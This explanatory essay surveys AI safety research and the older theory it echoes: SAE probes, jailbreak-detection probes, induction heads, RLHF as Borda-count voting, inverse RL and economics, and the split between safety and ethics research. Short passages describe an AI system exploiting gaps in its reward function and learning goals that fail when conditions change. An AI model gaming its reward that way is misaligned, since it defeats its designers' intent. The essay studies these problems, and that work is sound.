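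One version of the SAE probe lost much of its apparent advantage when it was compared with stronger baselines. SAE probes beat the other methods on 2.2% of datasets when all of them used only the last token of each text. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probe use the whole text, that share rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once they gave the other methods a good way to use the whole text too. Their informal summary, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes a repeated pattern in which "the improvements would disappear" once they found a strong baseline.

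Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognize harmful requests, then tested them on different datasets and on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to do better on the new data. Instead, an ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on it, while probes that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar examples but clearly worse on new ones.

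SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a mistake in their data. One feature that separated harmless from harmful requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set turned out to contain questions. The team removed such differences, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Even so, they gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025 and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

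### What the 2026 studies add

Jørgensen and Hansen partly defend SAEs. They labeled features by comparing them with tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts at the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With these labels, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model, but less well than prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and chose the steering strength separately for each. The result shows that some features work well for steering, but doesn't establish that an SAE has a good feature for every concept.

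Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them. They made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

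They also trained SAEs on a real language model while keeping some parts random. In one version, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These partly random SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| how well people's or models' descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| detecting concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

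Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees and still count as "close," so this version could learn quite a lot. The comparison is better evidence that the usual tests are too easy than that SAEs learn nothing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that SAEs can behave similarly without learning the same features.

### Whether the older literature would have helped

Older research contained at least two warnings that apply to SAEs. By 2018, some NLP researchers had found that probes could appear to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. In 2018, others showed that replacing a trained network's weights with random ones hardly changed some saliency maps. Korznikov and colleagues used a similar comparison, which researchers could have run on SAEs as soon as SAEs became popular in 2023.

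The other warning comes from research on entanglement. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can reliably separate the factors behind some data without labels unless it makes further assumptions. To see why, suppose that the true factors are two independent, normally distributed numbers, a and b. Then

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

are also independent and normally distributed. The data fit both pairs equally well, so nothing in them shows which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

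The proof doesn't rule out SAEs, because they also assume that only a few features are active at once. But SAE researchers later encountered a problem similar to one found in the experiments. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in a 2026 paper that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Someone who knew the 2019 results would have had good reason to check for this early.

Knowing the older work would probably have changed how researchers tested SAEs more than whether they tried them. Arora's success with word vectors would have encouraged them, and nobody could tell without trying whether the method would work on large language models. Better tests might have come about a year earlier, since SAEs became popular in late 2023 and the main negative results appeared in early 2025. That could have saved some of the effort spent making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately.

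But forgetting doesn't explain all of the delay. SAE researchers knew about linear probes, and Smith and colleagues were surprised mainly by how well the probes worked. The temporary rise to 19.6% came from an unfair comparison, not from a forgotten method. These tests also don't measure whether SAEs can reveal a concept nobody thought to look for, which is their main attraction. A linear probe can't do that because someone has to choose the concept first.

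### What the newer community added

The newer community also made its own discoveries. The best known is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. Each layer of a Transformer has several attention operations, called heads, that run in parallel. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to write "Lovelace" next. It does this with the help of a head in an earlier layer, which adds information to each word about the word before it. "Lovelace" therefore carries a record that it followed "Ada", and the induction head finds it by that record.

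NLP researchers had already described individual attention heads with predictable behavior. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the advance was to explain how pairs of heads work together, and it excited NLP researchers too. The explanation is incomplete because it doesn't cover how the model detects that a text is repeating.

In another case, Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small Transformer had learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It represented numbers as positions on circles and combined them with trigonometric identities such as

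cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

where w sets how far around the circle each step goes. Few people would have guessed this method in advance. Casper, who criticized the community for studying toy problems, called this work particularly thorough.

The community also brought people and money. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. A training program called MATS has brought in many researchers from outside machine learning, and Kantamneni and colleagues did their study of SAEs there. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who document the complaints about reinvention, also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They warn that some of the people and funding could leave if the safety community decides that the research doesn't help prevent catastrophes.

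## Learning human preferences and the older theory of choice

It is hard to write down exactly what makes a chatbot's answer good, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Developers use this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, or reward. They then train the language model to write responses with high rewards, usually with a penalty for straying far from how it wrote before.

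Reward models normally rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the rewards of responses A and B into the probability that an annotator prefers A:

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A has a reward of 1.1 and B has a reward of 0, the formula gives 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula also implies that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1, even if nobody has compared A with C.

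Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician best known for set theory, published the formula now called the Bradley-Terry model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this rediscovery and collects about two dozen ways to derive the formula.

Machine learning researchers reused the Bradley-Terry model with acknowledgment rather than rediscovering it. Paul Christiano and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry in the 2017 paper that made learning from human comparisons popular, and compared their method to the Elo ratings used in chess. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues also referred to the model by name in 2023, when they introduced a widely used method that needs no separate reward model. The model is still named after Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered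 it, instead of Zermelo, as Stigler's law would predict.

### When annotators disagree

The formula assumes that a single set of rewards explains everybody's choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied choices that also depend on hidden context, which is information the reward model isn't given. Examples are who the annotator is and whether the instructions were to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. They proved that the reward model then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other responses.

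For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The first column of numbers adds up each response's chances of winning against the other two, which gives the same ranking as the average. The second shows the best-fitting rewards, with C's set to 0.

| Response | Expected wins | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1.24 |
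| B | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4 | 0 |

B comes first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The reward model even predicts that 58% prefer B to A.

When the rewards fit as well as possible, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For example, the model gives B a 58% chance of beating A and an 82% chance of beating C, so its predicted wins total 1.4. Since a response with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, ranking by reward is the same as ranking by wins.

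Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation for wins to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry found it again, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed that the formula was correct for everyone's choices. In 2009 Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues published the connection with Borda count in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) credited a related result from 2014 and applied the connection to hidden context in RLHF. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) credits both the 2009 and 2023 papers, while *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits only the 2023 paper.

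Researchers cited Bradley and Terry without picking up the relevant theory. Christiano and colleagues published their paper eight years after the 2009 paper, and the result took another six years to appear in work on RLHF.

### What the reward leaves out

Borda count doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else. On average it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons favor answers without it, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

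More comparisons of the same kind won't reliably solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of each response from such comparisons, because the comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels. Halpern and colleagues describe later work showing that, under some assumptions about what people want, asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can reveal much more about how preferences vary.

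One experiment suggests that accounting for disagreement has practical benefits. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. In tests with jailbreaks, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. They also trained a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each response, and marked down responses with a wide range. This model preferred the harmful response 13% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. But the improvement came from modeling hidden context and did not require any theorem about voting.

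### Theorems from voting theory

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that AI developers should use it to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that seeing reward learning as Borda count, a voting rule, lets researchers draw on an established theory of how voting rules fail.

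The example with three responses shows several of these failures. A would win a majority vote against either of the others, which makes it a Condorcet winner, and Borda count doesn't always choose the Condorcet winner. The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. Without C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4. C might be just a clumsier paraphrase of B, and language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors. It works if preferences change only gradually between similar responses, but someone still has to decide how to measure similarity.

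Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60% who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's expected wins fall to 0.8 and A comes first. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that voters can sometimes gain by lying under any rule, not just Borda count, that picks a winner without using chance, if at least three options can win and no single voter decides the outcome.

Under Borda count, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Luise Ge and colleagues, identified a new failure by proving that a reward model can break this rule if it calculates rewards as a weighted sum of a response's features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) outlines the proof, which uses two responses with almost identical features. Their comparison hardly affects the fit, so training picks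 weights that suit the other comparisons, and these weights can put the two responses in the wrong order. The theorem covers a broad class of training objectives, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another common one wouldn't necessarily prevent the failure. The theorem doesn't establish how often the failure occurs.

Voting theory also offers alternatives to Borda count. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training, apparently just to remove noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The Copeland rule would put A first in the example. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training objectives for several voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately.

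Another alternative is for the language model to choose among responses at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities can beat in a majority vote. If majorities of equal size prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each response should appear a third of the time. Germain Kreweras introduced this idea, and Peter Fishburn developed it under the name "maximal lotteries". Others rediscovered it and called it the "game theory method" or the "von Neumann winner". Nash learning from human feedback, a recent alternative to reward models, has the same solution in the simplest case. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, among methods that see one comparison per annotator, it guarantees nearly the smallest possible loss of average satisfaction in the worst case. Researchers who recognize the older method can therefore draw on existing analysis and have a reason to use it.

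These results have limited direct use. The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. Real reward models are trained on only a few comparisons and must generalize to unjudged responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* also cites a proof that RLHF does respect majorities if only one person labels each pair. But the majority then consists of that one person, who may disagree with most of the population.

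Many people seem to have connected RLHF with voting at about the same time, which looks like what Merton called a multiple discovery. Ge and colleagues began their project in September 2023, and by May 2024 they could list nine independent papers linking social choice to RLHF.

### Inferring goals from behavior

A developer can try to work out what people want by watching what they do, instead of asking them to compare responses. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Economists had been doing something very similar since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In a well-known 1987 study, John Rust used a maintenance manager's decisions about when to replace bus engines to estimate the costs the manager was trying to avoid.

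In both fields, the person is in some situation s and chooses an action a. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next situation and β, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of being in a situation is

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

where the sum runs over the available actions. The probability of choosing an action is exp(Q(s, a)) divided by the same sum. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

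The two fields justify these equations differently. In Rust's model, the manager notices things that don't appear in the company's records, such as an odd noise, and these add a random amount to the value of each action. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed between 2008 and 2010, the person behaves as if there were a bonus for being unpredictable. If keeping the engine has a value of 2 and replacing it has a value of 1, the formula gives log(e² + e), or 2.31, and a 73% chance of keeping the engine.

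- For an economist, 2.31 is the average value of the better action once the manager has taken the unrecorded information into account.
- For a machine learning researcher, the average value is 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73, and the bonus for unpredictability is 0.58, which also makes 2.31.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the values and choice probabilities are exactly the same in both models, provided that the random amounts follow a particular bell-like distribution. (This is the same John Rust, so he has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check the algebra.) *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the two literatures as having "almost identical probabilistic structure but completely different vocabularies":

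| Inverse reinforcement learning | Dynamic discrete choice |
|---|---|
| reward | utility |
| policy | conditional choice probabilities |
| softmax | multinomial logit |
| soft Bellman equation | smoothed Bellman equation |
| entropy bonus | expected value of unobserved shocks |

Some machine learning researchers knew about this. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) credits Rust with deriving the same equations from "a completely different analysis" and calls for more exchange between the fields. Yet according to Rawat and Rust, another group independently derived the economists' version in 2024.

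### Why behavior doesn't reveal a single goal

Suppose a robot in a hallway always takes the north door, which leads to a charger. It may value charging at 10 and taking the door at nothing. If the discount factor β is 0.9, taking the north door is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Or it may value taking the north door at 9 and charging at nothing, which also makes taking the door worth 9. It behaves the same either way. But if somebody moves the charger behind the south door, a robot that values charging will go south, while one that values taking the north door will still go north.

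In general, one can choose any function h and replace the reward with

r(s, a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s)

without changing the behavior it predicts in the original environment. In the example, h is 10 in the room with the charger and 0 elsewhere. Economists call this the identification problem, and Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller had analyzed it by 1993, as had Rust by 1994. It matters for AI safety because a system could learn a goal that explains people's behavior perfectly and still do the wrong thing when conditions change.

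Machine learning researchers knew about the problem. Ng and colleagues described the same set of equivalent rewards in 1999, and Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that many rewards can explain the same behavior. But they could have taken from economics a more developed account of which extra assumptions solve it. One common assumption is that the reward for some action is known in every situation. For example, a reader who stops reading a serialized novel gets nothing more from it. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study that used this assumption to improve a machine learning method, which then estimated what readers wanted from the text of each chapter.

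A wrong assumption is dangerous because the model can still fit the observed behavior perfectly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that some conclusions need no such assumption, because they are the same for every reward function that fits the behavior. Observing people in two sufficiently different environments also helps, just as it would help to watch the robot after someone moved the charger.

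Economists have also gained from the comparison. Their standard methods become very slow when there are many possible situations, while machine learning methods can use neural networks to approximate the values. Rawat and Rust report that researchers at Google used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to learn which routes travelers prefer, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) uses the equivalence to develop one method for both fields. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same central equations as the older theory, but it has added substantial new methods and applications.

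### Contracts and safety engineering

Two other claims linking alignment to older fields rest on looser similarities. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. Neither can cover every situation, so an agent may follow the terms as written instead of doing what their author wanted. Economists have studied this problem for decades. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying people for what is easy to measure can make them neglect everything else. Similarly, an AI system can get high rewards by neglecting what its designers forgot to include in the reward function.

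The main objection is that contracts work partly because people and institutions fill in the gaps. A moving company's contract doesn't have to forbid its workers from knocking over a vase, because the workers know the customer would object and a court might agree. An AI system has no such background unless someone builds it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this and propose research on building AI that can fill in the gaps as people do. The two fields share an idea, and comparing them is most useful for showing what AI systems lack.

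Others say that AI risk management repeats system safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, weapons and chemical plants. Roel Dobbe argued in 2022 that AI developers should learn from this field, especially from Nancy Leveson's work on accidents that happen even when every part works as intended. AI safety researchers already write "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and took both the method and the name from other industries.

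The usual reply is that AI is fundamentally different. Engineers can list the ways a valve might fail because they know how it works, but they can't do the same for a language model, which interpretability researchers can only partly explain. This is a good reason not to rely on a list of failing parts, but it is a weaker objection to Leveson's approach, which also examines how operators, managers and regulators control a system.

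### How separate safety research is

Safety researchers may also miss work in AI ethics, a field much closer to their own. AI ethics deals with harms such as discrimination and unfair automated decisions, and it overlaps with AI safety on questions such as whose values a system should follow. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identified 6,442 papers on either subject at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. Five coauthorship steps connected 17% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

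But the communities are less separate than they appear from the 83% figure. Under the study's keyword-based labels, 51% of authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also emphasize that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics.

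References are a closer measure of what researchers read than coauthorship is. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model check 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers for references to the other field. It found none in 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. Only 59 papers both engaged seriously with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. Many papers don't need to, since a study of biased loan decisions can be thorough without mentioning AI systems that escape human control.

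Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that keeping the fields apart can encourage reinvention, but they didn't count cases of it. Neither study measured how often safety researchers cite economics or voting theory, where they would have found Rust's equations and the 2009 paper on Borda count.
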